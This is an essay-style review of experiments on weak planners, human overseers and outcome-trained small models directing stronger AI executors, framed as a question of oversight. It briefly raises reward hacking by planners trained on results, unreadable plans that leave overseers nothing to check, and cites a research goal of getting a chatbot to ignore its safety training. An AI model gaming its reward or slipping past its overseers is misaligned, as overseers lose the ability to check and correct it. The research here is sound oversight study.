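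For models below this level, Orogat and colleagues blame most of the loss on formatting. That doesn't easily explain GPT-4.1's results. It also never broke the format, yet when it both wrote and executed the plans, its score on the school maths problems fell by up to 16 points, from 94.2% with no plan to 80.7% with a strict-format plan and 78.2% with a free-text one.

When a model does worse with its own plan, the most likely reason is that planning commits it to an approach too early. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 83 programming-contest problems, with and without first writing an "editorial", a prose explanation of the algorithm. The editorials made almost no difference on average, but their effect varied widely between models. The share of problems solved rose from 28.9% to 45.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 51.8% to 45.8% for OpenAI's o3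 and from 41.0% to 31.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. The paper's explanation is that an incomplete or subtly wrong editorial can lock a model into a flawed plan.

The losses were mostly on the harder problems. With its own editorials, o3 gained 7.7 points on the easiest third of the problems but lost 14.3 points on the middle third and 10.3 on the hardest. GPT-OSS-120B solved four of the 29 hardest problems without an editorial and only one with its own. These numbers are small, and both models were following their own plans rather than a weaker model's. But an average loss of a few points under a weaker planner may likewise combine gains on easy problems with larger losses on hard ones.

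In longer software work, a plan can also conflict with habits the executor already has. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair real software, under eight variations of its plan. A poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Adding relevant extra phases early in the plan sometimes hurt too, especially if they didn't match the way the model would normally tackle the problem. A sensible plan could therefore still slow an agent down if the agent had learned to work in a different order.

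### When the executor sees only the plan

The executor in the office-task benchmark from Dong and colleagues has much less freedom than a coder with a page of advice. The planner may look up information but may not act. It writes a list of steps, each naming a software tool and the exact values to pass to it, along with a short note and a list of expected outcomes. The executor is instructed to carry out the steps in exactly that order, skip nothing and use no knowledge of its own, and its instructions have no slot for the user's original request.

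One task is to pay a bill saved in a file. The planner has to find the correct amount, 98.70, and put it in the plan. If a weak planner writes down the wrong amount, a strong executor that follows the plan will pay that amount, even though it could have read the bill correctly itself.

In the benchmark's runs without attacks by hostile users, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 64.4% of the tasks when it both planned and executed. It completed 33.8% when the older Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the plans. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 29.6% when it did both, so using the stronger model only as executor closed 12% of the gap between the two models.

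GPT-5-mini did even worse with a weak planner. It completed 70.2% of the tasks with its own plans and 48.7% with plans from the smaller GPT-5-nano, which completes 57.7% when it does both jobs. The share of the gap kept is −72%, meaning the system did worse when the stronger model carried out GPT-5-nano's plans than when GPT-5-nano did. Chance may account for some of this, as each score has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5-mini may also carry out bad instructions more faithfully.

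The Gemini results also show that a better executor helps much less when the planner is weak. With plans from Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash as the executor raised the completion rate from 40.8% to 64.4%. With plans from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same replacement raised it by only 4 points, less than a fifth as much.

But a binding plan from a weaker model does not always hurt performance much. Under the same strict instructions as before, DeepSeek-R1 completed 79.0% of the tasks with its own plans and 78.1% with plans from DeepSeek-V3. V3 completed 76.2% when it both planned and executed, so it was evidently a good enough planner for this work. Binding the executor mostly passes on the planner's mistakes, and V3 made few that R1 would have avoided.

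These percentages all compare one planner with another. Dong and colleagues did not report how well each model does when a single agent handles the whole request, and splitting up the work may itself hurt performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On a game that requires planning a sequence of steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better. We don't know which of these the office tasks resemble more closely. If splitting the work hurts performance on the office tasks, the executor loses more in total than the comparison between planners shows.

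*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports scores that seem similar to the Gemini results, but it is difficult to blame them on the small planner's weakness. A planner with 8 billion parameters handed out work to sub-agents with 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the system scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% respectively on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The paper concludes that planners limit such systems. But a 32-billion-parameter planner with sub-agents of the same size also scored 23.6%, with every agent using thinking mode, so the larger planner was apparently no better. Perhaps both planners lacked something that GAIA requires, in which case the stronger executor had little ability to lose.

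### Does the loss grow as the plan binds more?

The table shows the pairings with the largest gaps, plus the DeepSeek pair from the office tasks. Scores are percentages. The last column gives the share of the gap kept, measured first against the executor's score with no plan and then against its score with its own plan. For the office tasks, "planner alone" means the weaker model both planned and executed.

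| Planner → executor | Kind of plan | Planner alone | Executor, no plan | Executor, own plan | Executor, planner's plan | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B → GPT-4o-mini (Lee and colleagues) | advisory | 25.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 69.6 | 91% / 87% |
| Llama-3B → GPT-4o-mini | advisory | 42.8 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 90% / 83% |
| Llama-1B → Llama-3B | advisory | 25.2 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 43% / 61% |
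| DeepSeek-V4-Pro → GPT-5.6-Sol (Wang and colleagues) | advisory | 53.7 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 60.0 | 52% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro → V4.1-Flash | advisory | 53.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 25% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | advisory | 46.9 | 58.3 | – | 50.9 | 35% / – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash (Dong and colleagues) | binding | 29.6 | – | 64.4 | 33.8 | – / 12% |
| GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini | binding | 57.7 | – | 70.2 | 48.7 | – / −72% |
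| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | binding | 76.2 | – | 79.0 | 78.1 | – / 71% |

The two worst results on the own-plan measure both come from binding plans, which is what we'd expect if tighter plans lose more. But the advisory plans range from 25% to 91% on the no-plan measure, so bindingness can't be the whole explanation. The third binding pair lost less than a point. (Its share of 71% means little, because the gap is under 3 points.)

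The results make more sense if the loss depends on how often the plan is wrong on tasks the executor could have done by itself, and how often the executor follows a wrong plan. If the plan is wrong on 30% of those tasks and the executor follows a wrong plan half the time, it loses 15% of its successes, minus any tasks it completes only because of the plan. Making the plan binding means the executor nearly always follows a wrong plan, so the loss nearly doubles. If a good planner is wrong on only 2% of those tasks, as may have been the case for DeepSeek-V3, making the plan binding hardly matters.

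On this account, an advisory plan protects the executor only if the executor departs from it when it is bad. Agents often depart from plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), ordinary agents that first stated a plan and then worked step by step kept to its structure in only 22–45% of runs, and they kept to longer plans less often. But a high overall rate of departures doesn't guarantee that agents depart from the bad plans. GPT-OSS-120B was free to ignore its editorials in the contest problems, yet it scored 31.3% with its own and 59.0% with an expert's, so it relied on whichever it was given.

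The experiments differ in several other ways, and some of these differences track how binding the plan is so closely that the existing results can't separate their effects. The more binding plans are also more detailed, going from two sentences for the maths problems to a numbered outline for the programs and exact tool calls for the office tasks. Detail may do harm on its own. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), which added correct and incorrect hints to maths and reasoning problems, found that models were more likely to use complex hints in their reasoning, and that their accuracy dropped when those hints were wrong.

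The tasks also differ. Maths and programming problems contain all the necessary information, so an executor that distrusts the plan can start again from the problem. In the office tasks, much of the information is in emails, calendars and bank records, and the planner decides which of these are checked. A weak planner might do more damage there even if the executor could see the user's request.

At least one difference, though, should have reduced the losses from binding plans. The office planner could replan after each round, whereas the maths and programming planners wrote their plans once. The losses in the Gemini and GPT-5 pairs might therefore have been even larger with a single fixed plan.

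A simple, direct test would keep the office tasks, planner, executor and plans the same, but in half of the runs also show the executor the user's request and let it deviate from the plan. If Gemini 2.5 Flash then recovered most of its 30 lost points, the binding would have caused most of the loss. If it recovered few of them, the loss would have come more from its readiness to follow a bad plan, or from facts that the planner never looked up.

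*AOrchestra* (2026) comes closest to this, although it tested how much context sub-agents should receive and did not use a weak planner. A coordinating model handed work to sub-agents, and only the context it passed along varied. On the easiest tasks, sub-agents succeeded 94.7% of the time with the coordinator's full context, 89.5% with none, and 100% with only a relevant selection. On tasks of middling difficulty, full context did worse than none (77.8% against 81.5%), and a relevant selection again did best (88.9%). On the hardest tasks, all three arrangements scored the same. Showing the executor more than its own sub-task can therefore help, but someone has to choose what to show it, and a weak planner may choose badly.

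## Small planners trained on the results of their plans

The weak planners in those experiments had no training in planning for their executors, and small models with such training can do much better. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to direct far stronger models, and the combination often beats the strongest of those models working alone. But the small models learned from outcome feedback, a training signal based on the results of carrying out the plan. An overseer who judges plans in advance doesn't have that signal.

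### A 7B model that writes programs for GPT-4o-mini

Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to plan for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each plan is a short Python program, or workflow, that sends prompts to the strong model and combines its replies. One workflow has to serve a whole benchmark rather than a single question. The small model improves it in rounds:

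1. It reads a description of the task, the previous workflow and that workflow's results, then writes an analysis and a new workflow.
2. A trial on one example catches crashes, and the small model gets up to three attempts to fix them.
3. The strong model runs the workflow on practice questions with known answers.
4. The small model receives the accuracy and some of the questions that went wrong, and begins the next round.

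To collect training data, the researchers had the small model write five workflows in each round, ran them all and carried the best one forward. A workflow earned a reward of 1 if it beat every earlier one, 0.5 if it beat only the one before it, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the small model to imitate its own workflows, weighting each by its reward. At their settings, a workflow that earned 1 counted about 12 times as much as one that earned 0. Training on five benchmarks took about one GPU-hour.

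The trained model beat AFlow, the strongest rival method, by 2.9 to 24.6 percentage points across eleven benchmarks of maths, coding and question answering. AFlow uses GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to search for workflows without any training. On some benchmarks another rival beat AFlow, and the trained model's lead over the best rival on each benchmark ranges from 1.4 to 24.1 points.

Part of this lead comes from the rounds of trial and correction. On the seven benchmarks where GPT-4o-mini was the executor, AFlow averaged 66.9%, the untrained 7B model 69.1% and the trained one 74.3%, so about 30% of the lead existed before training. The rest seems to depend on the rewards used in training. When Nie and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the same data without weighting it by reward, it averaged 67.7%, less than the untrained model.

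The experiment never has GPT-4o-mini write its own workflows, so it can't show how much the executor gains or loses from a weaker planner. The nearest substitute is a test on GSM Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers. GPT-4o scored 55.0% when asked directly and 77.6% with a workflow that the 7B model had designed for GPT-4o-mini. But the GSM Hard workflow that Nie and colleagues print has the strong model write five programs, runs them and returns the most common answer. Much of the 22.6-point gain probably comes from the extra attempts and from doing the arithmetic in code. GPT-4o might well have suggested both if asked to plan.

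### What the reward teaches

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, applied outcome feedback to plans for single questions. Their Conductor, built mainly at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a 7B model that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step gives a sub-task in plain English, names the model that should do it, and lists the earlier answers that model may see. The workers include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The plans are fairly binding because they determine each worker's sub-task and which earlier answers it sees.

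In training, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each question and the workers carried out every valid one. A plan received 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if the software couldn't parse the plan. The training algorithm then made each plan more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If 16 of the 64 plans give the right answer and the other 48 give a wrong one, the average reward is 0.625, and each successful plan gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write plans with whatever features the 16 shared, without anyone having to understand why they worked.

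Training a planner on the results of its plans mostly reduces choice loss, because running the plans shows which of them work. Exclusion loss is harder to remove. If all 64 plans for a question are valid but none gives the right answer, they all score 0.5, and the planner learns nothing from that question. It can therefore only learn strategies that it already produces occasionally by chance.

Much of what a small planner learns is about its executors, such as which model is good at what and which instructions each responds to. A more capable model doesn't automatically know this. In *ToolOrchestra*, an NVIDIA-led project, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a pool of other models to call, including GPT-5-mini and a second copy of itself. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, fell from 35.1% with only basic tools to 21.2% with the pool.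 The researchers attribute the drop to GPT-5's tendency to hand most of the work to GPT-5-mini. An 8B model they trained on outcomes scored 37.1% with the same pool.

Outcome feedback can therefore make a model a better planner even if its general ability is limited. But planning skill still depends partly on general ability. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3B Conductor, which learned to pick the same workers as the 7B version but still did worse, and they attribute the difference to the larger model's better-written instructions. Small models seem to learn to choose workers more easily than they learn to write good instructions for them.

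The Conductor, a 7B model, also leaves much of its planning to stronger models. It divides the work among them, and they work out how to solve each problem. In a sample plan for a programming problem, one worker develops an efficient algorithm and another implements it. In the most successful arrangement on LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the approach before GPT-5 wrote the code. The weak planners in earlier experiments had to work out the approach themselves, which may explain much of the difference in results.

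### Half a billion parameters

Some planning jobs need very little general ability. In *MAO-ARAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for a system that answers questions using Wikipedia. The planner chooses from seven modules, such as "rewrite the question", "search" and "select documents", and lists their abbreviations in order. It writes no instructions for them. GPT-4o-mini does the language work in each module. The planner's reward is the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one (the F1 score).

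On two of the question sets, an untrained 7B planner averaged 50.1 and a trained one 54.2. Trained 1.5B and 0.5B planners both reached 53.9. However, Chen and colleagues first taught the two smaller models to copy the trained 7B planner. Copying alone brought them to 53.8 and 53.6, and training on outcomes added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. A 0.5B model can evidently learn this skill by copying a larger model, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned it from outcomes alone.

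This study also comes close to comparing the planner with an executor that plans for itself. In Search-o1, a rival method, GPT-4o-mini decides when to search and what to search for. It averaged 49.8 across all seven question sets, against 44.4 with the untrained 7B planner and 52.9 with the trained one. Using the weak planner therefore lowered the average by 5.4 points before training and raised it by 3.1 points afterwards.

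### Scores against the strongest model alone

Su and colleagues found the same reversal with stronger models. Their planner, Orchestrator-8B, calls a model or tool, reads the reply and decides what to do next, for up to 50 turns, rather than writing a full plan in advance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the untrained 8B model scored 4.7% with only basic tools and 30.6% when it could call stronger models. Training raised the second score to 37.1%. With GPT-5 using basic tools as the baseline, training raised the share of the gap kept from 85% to 107%, and on two other benchmarks from 89% to 105% and from 85% to 107%. The untrained model's high share is less impressive than it looks, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.

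In the table, "strong model alone" means the single model that did best on average, working without the small planner. It had basic tools in the rows from Su and colleagues and controlled its own searches in the row from Chen and colleagues.

| Planner and executors | Test | Strong model alone | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B → GPT-4o-mini (Nie and colleagues) | seven benchmarks | 61.3 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
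| 7B → GPT-4o-mini (Chen and colleagues) | seven question sets | 49.8 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| 8B → GPT-5 and others (Su and colleagues) | Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 | 30.6 | 37.1 |
| same | FRAMES (factual questions) | 74.0 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| same | τ²-Bench (tool use) | 77.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| 7B → GPT-5 and others (Nielsen and colleagues) | four benchmarks, little thinking | 64.1 | – | 72.4 |
| same | same four, full thinking | 79.4 | – | 80.5 |
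| Fugu-Ultra → GPT-5.5 and others (Sakana AI) | eleven benchmarks | 70.5 | – | 74.4 |

The trained planner wins in every row, but some of the margins are fragile. OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which would beat Orchestrator-8B, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. The Conductor's lead over the best single model fell from about 8 points to 1 when the workers could think at length before answering. A good plan may partly replace thinking that a strong model would otherwise do itself, so the planner would add less as that thinking improves. Across all seven benchmarks that Nielsen and colleagues tested with full thinking, the Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 74.8%.

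Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes the Conductor's successor, Fugu-Ultra, which directs Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and trailed slightly on three. In a longer task, an agent runs 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 on this task (lower is better) and the best single model averaged 0.9781, a smaller difference than the variation between Fugu-Ultra's own runs.

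Fugu's early users were less impressed than its benchmark results would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that, in the first days, several people found it good at reviewing code, but one said its work on a browser game was "notably worse than GPT 5.5", one of the models it directs. These are anecdotes, but they concern work with no automatic score, where there is the least reason to expect a planner trained on scores to do well.

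### The signal that advance review does without

These planners beat their executors by learning from results, which brings back the risk of reward hacking that judging plans in advance was meant to avoid. The experiments show that a weak model can become a good planner, but not that an overseer who sees only the plan could get the same performance.

A company that can score results reliably also has less need for a weak planner as a safeguard, because it could train or select the executor on the same scores. Nie and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for training the planner instead. Training the planner is cheaper, and companies often can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-4o. They also suggest that developers could train a small planner to avoid harmful workflows, but didn't try it.

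The amount of feedback matters too. The Conductor trained on the results of 51,200 plans (200 rounds of 256), while the junior engineer in charge of the billing migration might see the results of two or three migrations in her career.

One way around this would be to train a planner on tasks with reliable scores and then use it on tasks without them. The Conductor was not trained on three of its seven benchmarks, and it beat the best single model on all three by 0.4 to 2.7 points. But those benchmarks also consist of short problems that a computer can mark, so the wins are little evidence of how a planner would do on a task like the billing migration, where the quality of the result may not be clear for months.

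*AgentOrch* (2026) rewards a planner without running its plans, by measuring how closely each plan matches a reference workflow in structure and tool use. This avoids outcome feedback, but someone must already know a good plan. If the reference comes from a weak overseer, the planner learns to imitate the overseer's ideas, and the overseer's ability again limits how good the plans can be.

### Whether people can still read the plans

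The Conductor's plans are in plain English, and the workflows that Nie and colleagues print are short, commented Python programs that most programmers could understand in a few minutes. None of the rewards described above depends on clarity, so this readability is a by-product. It will probably last as long as the executors are ordinary language models, because they also need instructions they can follow.

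But a faster system may have no plan to read. To save time, Sakana AI designed the smaller version of Fugu to choose a worker directly from the numbers inside its network, before it has written any text. A user could learn which model received the question, but would have no written explanation to check. Orchestrator-8B does write out its reasoning at each turn, but an overseer would have to approve it step by step, because the later steps depend on replies that don't exist yet.

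An overseer may understand a plan and still be unable to judge in advance how well it will work. Anyone can understand a plan in which Gemini and Claude devise the algorithm and GPT-5 writes the code. The Conductor settled on this arrangement after trying GPT-5 as the planner early in training and getting much worse results. A person who read only the plan would have had little reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, and might reasonably have chosen GPT-5 to plan because it was the best of the three at competitive programming.

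## Plans written or edited by people

The planners in the last two sections were all language models, but the overseer of a real agent is usually a person. Far fewer experiments have had people write or edit the plans, and their results seem to conflict. An assistant's plans got slightly worse on average when ordinary users edited them, but coding agents did better when experts wrote their plans.

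### Editing an assistant's draft

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 workers from the online platform Prolific as they used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying off a credit card. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, drafted a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation by calling software tools.

The study had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the draft before the work began, and the others had to accept it as it was. About half of each group could supervise the execution, checking each action and correcting it if necessary. Everyone earned a small bonus for each perfect plan and each correct result.

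The researchers scored every final plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details, 3 if at least one action had the wrong purpose, and 2 if it broke the rules of the plan format. They chose the tasks so that three of the drafts were perfect and three were flawed.

In the table, arrows point from the scores for unedited plans to the scores for edited plans. The two scores after editing are for the group without supervision and the group with it, in that order.

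| Task | Draft's score | Score after editing | Correct results, unsupervised | Correct results, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% → 66% | 72% → 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% → 36% | 42% → 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% → 75% | 89% → 82% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% → 92% | 91% → 90% |
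| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% → 3% | 23% → 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% → 47% | 53% → 56% |

Editing did the most damage in the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should move to 8:00 in the evening. The assistant's draft plan was already perfect, and it gave the right result 95% of the time without supervision. After people edited it, that fell to 75%.

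The damage was smaller in the group that also supervised execution, whose edited alarm plans scored 4.8, compared with 4.3 in the other group. Both groups edited each plan with the same tools before it ran, so the difference is due either to chance or to what the supervising group had learned from watching earlier plans run.

The scale exaggerates the contrast between good and bad drafts, because a plan that scores 5 can only get worse. The flawed drafts are more informative. Only one of the three improved, the currency draft, which put two transactions into a single step. The assistant could turn each step into only one action, so it left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step, but only about one participant in ten got a correct result.

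The other two flawed drafts had a subtler problem, an action with the wrong purpose. Editing didn't raise their scores, probably because most people didn't notice the problem. Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% said they trusted each flawed plan. One participant who could edit wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who reported more experience with language models did not produce better plans.

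Plans that scored 3 or 4 led to correct results 59% of the time, compared with 67% for perfect plans and 2% for plans that scored 1 or 2. None of the differences in average results between the four groups was statistically significant, but the drop in the alarm task was.

These results may be a poor guide to how well an engineer would edit a plan for a codebase she knows. The participants were crowd workers without particular expertise, and the model was already old in 2025. It got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan. In the Japan task it usually picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request, so the plan hardly mattered. The one-action-per-step rule probably made editing harder too. Some edits may have been sensible ideas that broke the format, much as the strict CrewAI format caused problems for weaker models in the tests by Orogat and colleagues.

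On the other hand, the study by He and colleagues slightly understates the damage because it excluded four participants for producing more than three low-quality plans each.

### Why the same editor can help one planner and harm another

The value of an edit depends on how good the draft was. Suppose a fraction q of a plan's steps are right, and an editor corrects a fraction f of the wrong steps but spoils a fraction b of the right ones. The share of right steps then changes by

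(1 − q)f − qb

which is positive only if q is below f/(f + b).

An editor who fixes 30% of a plan's wrong steps and spoils 5% of its right ones breaks even when the planner gets 86% of its steps right. She raises the share of correct steps by 5.5 percentage points if the planner gets 70% right, but lowers it by about 3 points if the planner gets 95% right.

The same formula works for whole plans, and the Prolific study gives very rough estimates of its values. All of the currency tasks would have failed without editing, and editing rescued about 11% of them. It spoiled about 9% of the results in the alarm and flight tasks, averaged over both groups. At these rates, editing would break even if the planner got a little over half of its plans right. Half of the drafts in the study were perfect, which is consistent with the small and inconsistent effect of editing on the average result. But the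 11% estimate of f is probably too generous, because it comes from a single flaw that the tutorial had prepared people for.

As her agent improves, an overseer could therefore go from helping to harming even if she does nothing differently. She might also get worse at fixing errors, because a better planner's remaining errors are likely to be harder to see. If f fell from 30% to 10% in the example above, the break-even point would drop from 86% to 67%.

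She can reduce b more easily. She could ask the agent why a step is there before removing it, or change only the steps where she knows something the agent doesn't. Participants in the Prolific study used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding a step (183) and splitting one (126) combined. Deleting takes one click and no knowledge of the task. The junior engineer who cuts several hours of preparation from the billing migration because it looks like a delay makes the same kind of edit.

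An overseer who can only accept or reject plans can't add errors to them, but she may reject a good plan or choose the worse of two.

### A standard plan for repairing software

*From Plan to Action*, by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, tested plans that experts had written for an agent. The standard plan in SWE-agent has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. This plan follows long-established practice among programmers and is the same for every bug, but the agent is not required to follow it.

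The main experiment gave four models 497 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model.

| Version of the plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower than with the standard plan for all four models. Small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, large drop for the DeepSeek models, especially R1 |
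| Reproduction removed | Lower for all four |
| Validation removed | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Hardly any change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change in how most models worked |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196 |
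| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

All four models did better with the standard plan than with no plan, which is strong evidence that a human plan can raise an agent's results. Repeating the plan also improved results, which supports the same conclusion.

The experts' plan helped more when the model's default way of working was worse. Without the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still worked in roughly the standard way, so it added little. The DeepSeek models gained the most. Without it, they mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it, without writing tests.

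The versions with a phase removed most resemble a plan by an overseer who has overlooked something. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduce a bug without being told to, but they did so less consistently with a plan that omitted only that phase than with no plan. An omission can therefore make an agent less likely to do something it would have done unprompted. In the billing migration, an agent that would normally start by recovering the shapes of the data might skip that step because the engineer's plan leaves it out.

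This helps explain the study's finding that a poor plan is worse than none, but DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the effect. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, so the software couldn't run them. These were formatting failures rather than bad repair strategies. GPT-5 mini is a better example, because its performance fell only slightly without a plan and noticeably more when the plan was missing a phase.

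Extra phases can also hurt by distracting the model from its task. Running a project's existing tests is good practice, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often do it anyway. But when DeepSeek-V3's plan began with these tests, the long test output seems to have led it to fix the test environment instead of finding the bug.

Even the standard plan prevented some repairs. Liu and colleagues repeated runs to separate real effects from chance and found 4 to 16 bugs per model that the model reliably fixed only without the plan, roughly 1% to 5% of the bugs whose outcome was stable. In these cases, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing the patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. However, the models may have seen some of these fixes in training, so not all of them can be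 counted as better strategies that the plan suppressed.

These experts knew a sound method that the models did not apply reliably, so they were not weak overseers in the sense meant here. Even with their plan, DeepSeek-V3 failed to fix more than 60% of the bugs. The plan also seems to help less with harder bugs. On the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, the models followed their plans 13% less closely on average, and the paper suggests that such a general plan no longer guided them well.

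### Human plans for day-long projects

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents human plans for much larger jobs. Its 20 programming tasks average 104 source files and more than 15,000 lines of code each, and a typical one would take an expert over 1,000 minutes. In a single attempt without help, every agent passed fewer than 20% of the tasks, and most attempts stalled before they were 30% complete. A plan might be especially useful when an agent goes wrong that early.

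Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, passed 58.3% of the tasks with a human plan and 61.7% when a person also guided it during the work. It passed 55.0% without a human plan, when it could see its test results and try again. Feng and colleagues conclude that human help improves results significantly more than self-correction does. For this agent, however, the human plan beat self-correction by only 3.3 points, which is two runs out of 60 if each task ran three times, as in the main experiment.

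Good outcome feedback therefore helped nearly as much as a person's plan. A person's plan is still valuable where no test exists, but the person then has to get it right without one. The benchmark's makers had written a working solution to every task. If the plans came from people who had seen those solutions, the results show how much an agent gains from someone who already knows the answer, which is close to the opposite of a weak overseer.

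The editing formula suggests that a similar plan would add less to a model stronger than Opus 4.6, because that model would get more right on its own.

### Learning to reason without human examples

A human plan could also limit a model to human methods when it might have found better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, gives this worry some support. It argues that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

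The main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format. R1-Zero learned to check its own work, reconsider and switch strategies without first being shown any worked examples. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages.

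The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason well without copying human reasoning, at least when a computer can check the answers. It doesn't show that human patterns limit what a model can discover. To show that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with human examples and one without, and find that the examples led to worse results. Programs that learned board games without human data come closer to such a test.

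DeepSeek's next step, if anything, points the other way. Before R1's reinforcement learning, the company gave the model a small set of examples based on people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the work, DeepSeek then observed better performance than with R1-Zero. The examples helped to fix the form of the output, so readability and performance improved together in this case.

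R1 still learned mostly from outcomes, but DeepSeek relied less on outcomes for tasks where it couldn't reliably score answers. For those tasks, people wrote or labeled training data, and DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps because longer training on an unreliable reward makes reward hacking more likely.

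## Whether reviewers can pick the better plan in advance

An overseer who only approves plans can't make them worse by editing them, but she improves the outcome only if she can tell better plans from worse ones before there are any results. Most direct tests of this skill come from AI research, where an idea for a method is a kind of plan and benchmark scores later measure how well it worked.

### Experts and pairs of research ideas

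*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) showed experts two ideas for the same research goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which would do better. The correct answer was the idea that beat the other on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

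The 25 experts worked on language technology. Five of them judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The majority picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. With so few pairs, the true accuracy of such panels could be from about 35% to 63%.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic scored 60.0%, but they chose those experts based on answers to these same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so a score of 60% is no evidence that some of the experts could do better than guessing.

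### Models as judges

Their own system did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). It combines a search tool for research papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. The lead of seven pairs could be partly luck, but the system also got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got only about half of those pairs right.

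A high score could also mean that the system already had access to the answers. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and the search tool returned only papers from before the cutoff. The descriptions left out all results. Papers usually report that their new method wins, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea, but accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to favor them either.

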